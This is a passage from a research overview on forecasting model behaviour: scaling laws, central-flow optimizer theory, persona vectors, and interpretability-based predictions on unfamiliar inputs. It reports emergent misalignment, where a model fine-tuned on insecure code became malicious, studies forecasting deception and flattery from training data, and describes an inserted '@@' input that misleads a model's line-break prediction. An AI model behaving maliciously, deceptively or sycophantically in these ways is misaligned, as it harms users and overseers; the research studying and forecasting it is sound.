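A language model has a low loss if it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in text it hasn't seen. To forecast the loss of a large model, researchers train a series of smaller ones and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to their losses. The most widely used form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Researchers fit E, A, B, α and β to the small models, then put the large model's N and D into the formula.

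For example, suppose α and β are both 0.3, which are invented values. Since 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5, using ten times as many weights roughly halves the second term, and using ten times as much text roughly halves the third.

| Weights | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 200 million | 3.4 (measured) |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 2.6 (measured) |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.2 (measured) |
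| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.0 (forecast) |

The loss fell by 0.8 and then by 0.4, so the next fall should be 0.2. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the amount of training data (D), so the forecast avoids a run that would take about 100 times as much compute as the largest one measured.

If the researchers had trained the second model slightly badly and measured 2.65 instead of 2.6, the falls would be 0.75 and 0.45, and each fall would seem to be 60% of the one before. The forecast for the fourth model would drop to 1.93. The forecast for a model with a trillion weights, two steps further up, would drop from 1.85 to 1.67.

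Such errors are easy to make, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. The results depended most on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. They could not reliably fit a law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. With 64 combinations, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

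Small models are especially hard to tune. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Sixteen random tries would therefore all miss that range about 27% of the time for the smaller model and about 0.5% for the larger one.

This sensitivity also helps explain a disagreement about how to scale language models. Kaplan and others concluded in 2020 that developers should increase the number of weights much faster than the amount of data, and as a result several early language models were trained on too little text. In 2022 Hoffmann and others found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the difference to choices of method, including tuning, that affect small models most.

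### From loss to skills

Developers usually care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same skills when they reach the same loss, whatever their size or design. But we can't predict from this which skills a model will have at a loss that no model has reached.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly enough to follow a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39%). As the loss fell, performance on the other 28 either got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too noisily or showed no trend.

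The same task can also give different results in different experiments. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's models but followed a regular trend in another's. The groups had used different architectures and question formats. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's models showed no trend only because their losses covered too narrow a range. The 39% figure may therefore not hold outside the experiments it came from.

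Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because of the steps evaluators use to calculate them (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). The evaluator keeps only the model's next-token probabilities for the listed answers, rescales them to add up to 1, picks the answer with the highest probability, and marks it right or wrong.

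To forecast a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, one must forecast the probabilities it gives the wrong answers, which the loss on the right answer doesn't include. Suppose the right answer is C. A small model gives C a probability of 30% and B 25%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives C 35% and B 40%, so it gets the question wrong even though its loss on the right answer is lower.

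*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports better forecasts from a neural network trained to predict other networks' scores. This network uses losses on individual tokens, whereas the usual method averages them into a single number. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, 44% lower than that of the standard curves. Averaging the losses evidently discards information that helps predict skills. The method is still extrapolation, because the predictor learns how scores usually develop and contains no account of how a model acquires a skill.

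### The edge of stability

A theory of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is based on part of the mechanism of training. It treats the loss as a landscape and describes how the weights will move through it, but not what any feature or circuit does.

The important property of the landscape is its sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. As with the gap between two training runs, each step multiplies a small displacement in that direction by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate and S is the sharpness, so displacements grow once S exceeds 2/η. If the learning rate is 0.01, this threshold is 200. The weights swing from one side of the valley to the other at a sharpness of either 190 or 210, but the swings shrink at 190, where the multiplier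 is −0.9, and grow at 210, where it is −1.1.

Training can cross this threshold and still succeed. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe a small image network trained with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. The sharpness reached 200 by about step 2,900. The weights then swung more and more widely, and the loss rose. But the sharpness soon fell below 200 and the swings died down. For the rest of training the sharpness hovered near 200, while the loss fluctuated over short periods and fell over long ones. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. They do not yet know why the sharpness climbs to the threshold.

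A toy loss with two weights shows what brings it down again. It is a simpler version of an example that Berthier (2026) analyzes in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − sy

Here *x* is the position across a valley and *y* the position along it. The curvature across the valley is *y*, so the valley gets narrower as *y* increases. The small positive constant *s* makes the valley floor slope down toward the narrow end. One step of gradient descent gives

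x → (1 − ηy)x

y → y + η(s − x²/2)

While *x* is close to zero, *y* rises by about η*s* per step. Once *y* passes 2/η, the swings in *x* start to grow. When *x*² exceeds 2*s*, *y* falls until the swings have shrunk again. The swings therefore move the weights back to where the valley is wider.

### Forecasting the average path

If the toy goes through a full cycle, *y* ends where it began, so its rises and falls cancel. The average of *s* − *x*²/2 over the cycle is then zero, so we can calculate that the average of *x*², the squared size of the swings, is exactly 2*s* without following any of them.

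Cohen and colleagues use a similar argument for real networks. They average over the swings and obtain a differential equation for the smoothed path of the weights, which they call the central flow. When one direction has reached the threshold, the equation is

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

σ² = 2⟨∇S(w), −∇L(w)⟩ / ‖∇S(w)‖²

The first term in the brackets is ordinary descent, and the second pushes the weights toward lower sharpness, with a strength that depends on σ², the average squared size of the swings. Cohen and colleagues found σ² by solving for the only value that holds the sharpness at 2/η. On the floor of the toy valley, ∇S is (0, 1) and −∇L is (0, *s*), so the formula gives σ² = 2*s*, as before. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation becomes gradient flow, the standard smooth approximation of gradient descent.

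Usually several directions reach the threshold, and their swings affect one another in complicated and often chaotic ways. For this case, Cohen and colleagues replace σ² with a covariance matrix, and their conditions again allow only one solution. During a stretch of training with three unstable directions, the predicted variances closely matched the measured ones, although the individual swings looked erratic.

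Feedback makes the average easier to predict than the swings. A small difference in one swing can alter the timing and size of later ones, but the sharpness returns to the threshold either way. The slow movement of the weights depends on the swings almost entirely through their average squared size, so errors in the details of the swings have little effect on a forecast of that movement. Similarly, the weather network forecast slow variables better because it did not track the fast ones.

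Berthier quantifies the separation between fast and slow motion. Let ε be a small number that measures how gentle the slope along the valley is compared with its walls. The swings change direction at every step, the cycles in which they grow and shrink take on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. If ε is 0.0001, these times are about 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. Many cycles pass before the weights have moved far along the valley, so the irregularities average out. Berthier calls the derivation formal rather than rigorous, and notes that in some artificial examples the sharpness doesn't stay at or below the threshold and the central flow gives wrong predictions.

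### Accuracy and cost

Cohen and colleagues ran the central flow alongside gradient descent on six kinds of small network. The image networks learned from 1,000 photos in four classes, and the others learned to sort lists of eight numbers, using at most about 1,000 examples. The central flow generally stayed close to the real weights and matched the smoothed loss curve, while gradient flow drifted away. The central flow also worked well for RMSProp, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

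The forecasts got worse at high learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks that use functions with sharp corners, such as ReLU. They were also less accurate with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, than with squared error. All the runs used every training example at each step and no momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Cohen and colleagues expect the flow to hold for larger networks because the edge of stability appears there too, but testing this would take too much computation.

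Even for small networks, following the central flow takes far more computation than training. Cohen and colleagues took four steps along the flow for each training step, and each of the four required computing the sharpest directions of the loss and its third derivatives. In *Edge Flow*, Marion (2026) proposes a model that needs less computation, about three times as much as gradient descent. It also reproduces the first cycles of sharpness that the central flow averages away. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) shows how several such models are related and reports that Regis has extended one of the underlying ideas to two kinds of momentum.

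All of these equations need the actual starting weights and fresh gradients from the data throughout, so none of them saves anyone a training run. The stability threshold, however, can give a forecast almost for free. In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues added a penalty on steep gradients to the loss. With a penalty of strength τ, each step multiplies a displacement in the sharpest direction by

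1 − ηS − ½ητS²

The swings grow once ηS + ½ητS² exceeds 2, where S is the sharpness. For η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, this happens at a sharpness of about 78, and the network's sharpness did level off there instead of at 200. Anyone could do this calculation before training, but the forecast depends on the sharpness climbing that far, which the theory assumes and doesn't explain.

### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

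The central flow predicts how the weights will move, but not what the finished model will be like. This limitation matters in fine-tuning, because narrow training data can have surprisingly broad effects. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts that Betley, while training a model to write insecure code for another experiment, happened to ask it about its alignment. The model had become malicious in areas unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment.

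In 2025 Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors, which offer a way to anticipate such changes. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery or malice. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers start with a description of the trait in words. They collect activations while the model shows the trait and while it doesn't, then subtract one average from the other:

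v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

To forecast with *v*, researchers run the model on the proposed training data before any fine-tuning and measure how far its activations *h* lie along *v*, which is the projection *h*·*v*/‖*v*‖. Suppose a toy model has two activations, which average (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it, so *v* is the difference, (2, 0). If the activations average (2.5, 4) on the training answers and (1.2, 1) on the model's own answers to the same questions, the training data lies 1.3 units further toward the trait. The projection does not measure the difference in the second activation, which may reflect a new topic or style.

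*Where is the Mind?* suggests why this might work. Fine-tuning can have much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the activations at every forward pass. If that vector points along an existing persona direction, fine-tuning acts like steering the model in that direction. Steering experiments support the causal part of this account, since adding the vector for malice makes models misbehave and subtracting it suppresses the misbehavior.

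According to *Concept Influence* (2026), Runjin Chen and others showed that persona vectors can identify training data that will give a model a trait. The paper reports that combining such vectors with gradients, which estimate how training on each example would change the model, improves accuracy.

### How reliable are the directions?

A forecast of this kind needs a direction in the model's activations that keeps its meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives encouraging evidence that this can happen. Directions taken from early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, still steered the same traits in the finished model.

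Other results vary more from trait to trait. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used AUROC to measure how well the directions distinguish texts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with some quality scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The impoliteness direction identified contemptuous answers with an AUROC of 0.98, but the sycophancy direction scored only 0.57 at separating answers that pushed back against the user from those that did not. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method finds no usable direction for some traits, though researchers can sometimes use one from a related fine-tuned model.

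Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested a related method that doesn't single out a trait. They averaged the untuned model's activations over the training data, added a multiple of this average to the model's activations as it answered new questions, and used those answers as the forecast. The training data had been screened to remove any obvious connection with the preference it would create. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each target when the model was asked for its favorite animal, leader or place.

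| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts were close. The one for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the one for New York City had the wrong direction. The forecasts were off by about 40 percentage points on average, compared with 46 for predicting no change. Wang and colleagues also chose the multiple that gave the best result, which a forecaster could not do without knowing the outcome. Their keyword search and language-model judge detected nothing in the same data, so the activations seem to contain some warning. The method took about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning.

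Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for warnings in preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. They use sparse autoencoders to find features that are more common in the preferred answers. The reason to expect a model to learn these features comes from a formula for the ideal result of such training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

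The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model to its old behavior. Suppose the data in effect gives flattering answers an extra reward of 0.2, other things being equal, and β is 0.1. The odds of flattery then rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so a model that flattered in 5% of its answers would do so in 28%. Real training may not produce the full increase. Bhalla and colleagues applied their method to Dolci, a widely used open data set, and found that training on it made a model easier to trick into breaking its safety rules.

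### A forecaster that only reads the data

Forecasts from activations should be compared with forecasts made by reading the training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test of over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular data set would significantly increase one kind of misbehavior, such as deception. The questions covered 17 models and 32 data sets, with the five most capable models reserved for the final test. They measured the models' misbehavior with multiple-choice questions.

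Leading language models did poorly when asked directly for a forecast, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. Chen, Lee and colleagues did better by having a language model inspect the data and rate how consistently the data pushed toward a specific misbehavior and how strongly it pushed toward misbehavior of any kind. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often the specific misbehavior had emerged in earlier runs and how often the untuned model already showed it. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. The misbehavior emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would give a Brier score of about 0.17.

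Chen, Lee and colleagues could not run Wang and colleagues' method for comparison on the proprietary models they tested, because it needs a model's activations. They also studied only data sets of 1,000 examples. When they used the forecasts to remove harmful examples from real training data, the models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

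### Understanding or extrapolation?

Scaling laws and the neural network that predicts task scores depend entirely on extrapolation. The central flow depends on understanding how gradient descent behaves near the stability threshold, but not on understanding what the network has learned. Forecasts from persona vectors combine knowledge of the mechanism with extrapolation. Steering experiments show that the directions affect behavior, but researchers still have to learn from earlier runs how far a data set will move a model along a direction.

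The forecaster that reads the data also extrapolates from earlier runs, but an idea about mechanism helped its designers choose what to measure. Its most useful signal is the rating for misbehavior of any kind. They included that rating because earlier research had linked emergent misalignment to a broad persona inside the model.

The difference matters most when conditions change. A law that relates loss to skill for one mix of training data may fail for another, and finding out requires new runs. The stability calculation, by contrast, gave the right sharpness when a penalty lowered the threshold from 200 to 78, without being fitted to earlier runs.

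## Does knowing the mechanism predict answers to unfamiliar inputs?

A network that does well on familiar inputs may have learned any of several rules that give the same answers on those inputs but different answers on new kinds of input. As with the clock network, its internals might show which rule it uses. A forecaster could then study the network on familiar data alone and predict its answers to new kinds of input.

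### Counting or nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on 270 small transformers, which they trained to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data. Let o(*j*) be the number of parentheses opened in the first *j* symbols, c(*j*) the number closed, and *n* the length of the string. The counting rule accepts a string if

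o(*n*) = c(*n*)

The nesting rule also requires that

o(*j*) ≥ c(*j*) for every *j*

The rules disagree about the string `())(`.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| Opened minus closed so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The counting rule accepts this string because it has two opening and two closing parentheses. The nesting rule rejects it because the third symbol is a closing parenthesis with no earlier opening parenthesis left to match.

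The training data contained no strings with equal counts but faulty nesting. The counting rule and the nesting rule accepted the same half of the examples, so a model could learn either rule and get everything right. The 270 models differed in their number of layers and attention heads, their random seeds and their weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings with equal counts but faulty nesting. Of the models, 66 accepted every new string, as the counting rule does, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, which mostly matches the nesting rule.

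Another 18 models, all with a single layer and no weight decay, accepted the new strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. This rule would be right on only about three in four familiar strings, so the models must have been doing something else there, and no test on those strings could have revealed the rule. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the finished models suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones.

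### Forecasting the rule from attention

Each model outputs its answer at a marker after the last symbol. Using only familiar strings, Li and colleagues measured how each attention head distributes its attention from that marker. They searched for heads whose attention separates violations, the positions where more parentheses have closed than opened, from other positions. On the familiar string `()))`, which is invalid under both rules, such a head might put 40% of its attention on each of the last two symbols and 10% on each of the first two. A head that attends more to the other positions also qualifies, since it separates the two groups equally well.

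They flagged a model if at least one head did this on 80% or more of the familiar strings with both kinds of position. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of the flagged ones followed the nesting rule on most of the new strings. These made up 68% of all the models that did so. None of the one-layer models had such a head, and none learned the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on held-out models. They compared the flag with a classifier based on simpler attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight, and with a forecast from depth, width and weight decay alone. The table gives the AUROC of each forecast, where random guessing scores 0.5.

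| Basis of the forecast | Held-out models chosen at random | Held-out models with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simpler attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Depth and weight decay strongly affect which rule a model learns, so a forecaster with records of similar models predicts better without looking inside. Internal evidence is useful when the settings are new and those records no longer help. Even then, the forecaster needs to know the two candidate rules, because the idea of looking for violations came from the nesting rule. For a large language model, the relevant rule may be one that nobody has thought of.

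The same approach worked less well on language. Li and colleagues analyzed 79 transformers that turn statements into questions. In the training sentences, the main verb's auxiliary always comes first, as in "My dog does like the ravens that do dance," so a model could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main verb's. The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main verb's gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

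This time the sign was a head in the first three layers that put more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had such a head, and 76% of those mostly moved the main auxiliary in the new sentences. Of all the models that mostly moved the main auxiliary, 85% had such a head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models mostly moved it. Guessing that every model would do so is right for about 67% of them, while predicting from the head is right for about 72%. The gain is small, but the models share the same training settings, so a forecaster could not have used the settings instead.

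### A sign that isn't a cause

To test whether the violation-tracking heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the string. This removes any attention pattern but leaves the rest of the network alone. Models with heads that always favor violations followed the nesting rule less after this ablation. Sign-matching heads favor violations only when the last symbol is a violation, and otherwise favor the remaining positions. Models with these heads followed the rule more closely after the ablation, so the heads had been working against the rule even though their presence was a sign that a model followed it.

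This result depends on how the heads were sorted. For the ablation test, Li and colleagues sorted them by their behavior on the new strings, where a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favored violations instead. When they sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, as the forecast does, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. But the heads that were sign-matching on new strings also predicted the nesting rule about as well as the other type, so heads can predict the rule without causing the model to follow it. The question-forming models are a simpler example, because ablating their telltale heads changed how strongly they preferred the main auxiliary by less than one percentage point on average.

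Sign-matching heads may indicate that a model nests without causing it to. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may do something useful on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones. Either would explain why they appear in models that nest.

The ablations also show that an intervention's effect on familiar data can be a poor guide to its effect on unfamiliar data. Forcing attention to be uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed the answers to new strings substantially. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Li and colleagues think the networks have backup mechanisms that can replace the lost attention patterns on familiar strings but not reliably on others. If so, when ablating a part has no effect on familiar data, that is weak evidence that the part is unimportant.

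### Testing whether the mechanism is still working

Causes mattered more in a study of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether the model would answer altered prompts correctly. They reasoned that the model is more likely to answer an unfamiliar prompt correctly when it uses the same mechanism it uses to solve familiar ones.

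One task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had suggested that models solve it by determining whether the answer is the first or the second name. To find where the model stores this position, the researchers search for directions in its activations that change the answer as expected when their values are copied from one prompt to another. For example, if the copied position is "first" and the other prompt names Alice and then Bob, the model should answer "Alice".

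Counterfactual simulation uses these swaps to check an unfamiliar prompt. The model first answers the prompt, and the researchers record its activations *r*_new. They then take a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, with activations *r*_old, and replace only the part that stores the position:

*r* = (I − QᵀQ)*r*_old + QᵀQ*r*_new

The rows of the matrix Q are the directions found earlier. Suppose there are only two activations and Q picks out the first. If *r*_old is (3, 5) and *r*_new is (7, 2), the mixture is (7, 5). The researchers repeat the swap with many familiar prompts. The predicted probability that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct rises with the share of swaps that produce the name implied by that answer.

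Value probing takes less computation. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to predict the variable's value from the same directions, then apply it to the new prompt. They are more confident that the model will answer correctly if the classifier gives "first" a probability of 95% than if it gives 55%. A low probability may mean the activations lie near the boundary between two values or far from anything in the familiar data.

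Huang and colleagues compared these methods on five tasks, each with two kinds of altered prompt. The alterations were not meant to change how the task should be solved, but they lowered the model's accuracy. The table gives the AUROC for one alteration per task. Its last two columns give the best score from the model's output probabilities, which indicate its confidence, and the score of a probe trained to detect correct answers from the activations at the prompt's last token.

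| Task and alteration | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Confidence | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency symbol | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Who receives the gift? Names from another language | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Recalling a fact, with different examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| MMLU, with distracting text | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
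| Following an instruction, reworded | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten alterations, but not always on familiar prompts. In the price task, the last-token probe scored 0.96 on familiar prompts, against 0.91 for simulation, but a new currency symbol reduced the probe's score much more than simulation's. Confidence also outscored simulation at least once, with 0.93 against 0.86 when the instruction-following prompts became longer.

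The advantage comes partly from the method and partly from the features. Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of correctness probe on the causal variables and on the rest of the activations. The probe on the causal variables predicted correctness clearly better for seven of the ten alterations, about equally well for two and worse for one. Some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them equally well whether or not it later makes a mistake.

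These methods still require running the model. Counterfactual simulation needs the model's answer to the new prompt and then one more run for each swap. The methods predict whether the model's answer is right, which is useful when nobody knows the right answer. They also require someone to have worked out at least part of the mechanism. On MMLU, which covers subjects from law to algebra, the known mechanism was little more than the multiple-choice format, and simulation had only a small advantage over confidence.

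### Do the two studies conflict?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal its behavior. The sign-matching heads are a counterexample to this as a general claim, but the two studies are mostly about different questions.

Li and colleagues compared many networks and predicted which rule each had learned. An attention head that plays no part in the rule can still help predict the rule if the same training tends to produce both. Huang and colleagues studied one network and predicted which of its answers were right. The network's training history is the same for every prompt, but its mechanism may work on some prompts and fail on others, so it is sensible to check the mechanism directly.

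A forecaster can trust a sign that isn't a cause only if someone has already seen it together with the behavior in many networks, and developers rarely have hundreds of comparable copies of a large model. The link between sign and behavior may also weaken in networks trained differently, as the drop from 0.85 to 0.73 suggests. A causal mechanism can also fail to carry over to unfamiliar inputs, since the same ablation had very different effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings. Researchers therefore have to test both kinds of forecast on the inputs they care about.

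### Designing an input that misleads a model

Knowing a mechanism can also suggest where a model will go wrong. Many documents limit every line to about the same length, so a language model has to predict when a line will end. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this without seeing the page.

The model estimates how many characters the current line contains and how long the previous lines were. It represents each count as a point on a curve that twists through about six dimensions of its activations. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so they respond when the current line is nearly full. Later parts of the network compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In one test prompt, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line already has 42. Adding a space and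 "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line. When the researchers replaced the count in the activations with a different one, the model's prediction changed accordingly.

The counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but Gurnee and colleagues found that in records of code changes, some of them attended to the symbol "@@" instead, which marks a place where the count might sensibly restart. This suggested that adding "@@" to ordinary prose would disrupt the count. The researchers added it to the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length. As they had expected, the heads attended to it, and the model no longer correctly predicted a line break.

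They inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same places to test whether any odd characters would have the same effect. Before any insertion, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered this somewhat but left a line break as the most likely prediction. A few disrupted the prediction strongly, mostly pairs that occur in code or are used to separate pieces of text. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

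This forecast for an unfamiliar input was successful, since the mechanism suggested a specific failure before anyone had tried the input. It predicted the kind of error but not its size, and the comparison with other pairs used only one prompt. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* recommends using interpretations this way, to design tests for failures that existing evaluations miss. A mechanism can be useful for this without predicting every answer, because running the model will quickly show whether the suspected failure is real.

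### Several explanations for one network

These forecasts depend on finding the right mechanism, but several explanations may fit the same network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list all its possible circuits.

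They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly by themselves. Each circuit also had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, making more than 45,000 explanations. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two ways of computing XOR:

(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)

(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)

These formulas show how different algorithms can give the same answers. The researchers searched the network for places where it might implement each candidate algorithm and found 159 matches that passed a swap test like the one used in counterfactual simulation. Both candidates had perfect matches.

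As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic tasks reduced the number but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

Having several explanations may not matter if they all predict well. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics describe the same motions in different terms, and a forecaster can use either. For XOR with inputs of exactly 0 or 1, there are only four possible inputs, and every explanation gives the same four answers. But explanations can agree on the tested inputs and disagree on others, as the counting and nesting rules for parentheses do. A forecaster then needs evidence from inside the network to choose between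 them. Attention patterns helped with the parentheses, but the XOR network shows that even perfect scores on standard tests of circuits and algorithms may not single out one explanation.

### Simplifications that fail on new data

An explanation that fits familiar data can also mislead because it leaves too much out. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured this by comparing simplified networks with the originals. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that hasn't been closed.

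An attention head selects which parts of its input to use by comparing lists of numbers called keys and queries. Researchers often reduce these lists to their few most important dimensions to plot and interpret them. When Friedman and colleagues kept only four dimensions of the keys and queries in the second layer, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified network often made different predictions. Someone who relied on the simplification would have underestimated how well the original network generalized.

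Another simplification gave the opposite error. The second-layer head usually puts nearly all its attention on one bracket, so the researchers forced it to put all its attention there. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than any in training, which the original got right about 75% of the time. On those strings, the original's attention had spread to other brackets, which contributed to its errors.

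Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified keys and queries kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer ones that the network needed for new cases. This is an error in the forecaster's laws, like the slightly wrong rule in the weather example. Using more varied data to choose the dimensions might help, but it could still miss an important feature that varies little in the activations.

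The gap was less consistent in larger transformers trained on Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but about equally well on Java with deeper nesting. Simplifying one attention head that copies earlier text reduced agreement on words that had already appeared in the code to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for other languages. The effect was smaller for spaces and common programming words, which a model can often predict from nearby text.

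### Do circuits reproduce a model's mistakes?

An explanation of how a model succeeds can also fail to explain its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested a well-known circuit that researchers had identified in GPT-2 small, an early language model, for the task of naming who receives the gift. They kept this circuit, replaced the rest of the network's activity with averages, and checked whether the circuit chose the same name as the full model. They tested three automatically discovered circuits the same way.

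The four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. In one set of 26,000 prompts, the model made only 225 errors, so a forecaster with no circuit could always guess the correct name and mispredict the model only 225 times. If a circuit matched 99.5% of the model's correct answers and 15.2% of its errors on that set, as the well-known circuit did in the main test, it would mispredict the model about 320 times, making it slightly worse than always guessing the correct name.

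Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the missing information by adding back 63 combinations of attention head and position that the well-known circuit leaves out. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the full model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. In one traced case, a restored head changed how the circuit used the context, which made the circuit choose "Courtney" over "Sara", as the full model had.

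Wrong answers often win by a small margin, so small omissions from a circuit can easily change them. When Zhang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers with similar margins, several of the gaps shrank, though they persisted in all the gift-task circuits. They also tested multiple-choice science questions on three newer models with up to eight billion weights. They derived one circuit from data in which a two-billion-weight Gemma-2 model got 38% of the questions wrong. The circuit reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones, so including many errors in the data doesn't ensure that a circuit captures them.

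### Comparing internal tools with simple questions

Barez and colleagues propose testing whether people who are shown an explanation of a model predict its behavior on held-out inputs better than people who aren't. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with language models making the predictions. They trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each input had ten fields, and each rule used between one and four of them. For example, a rule might depend on whether logging is off and whether the estimated risk exceeds 70.

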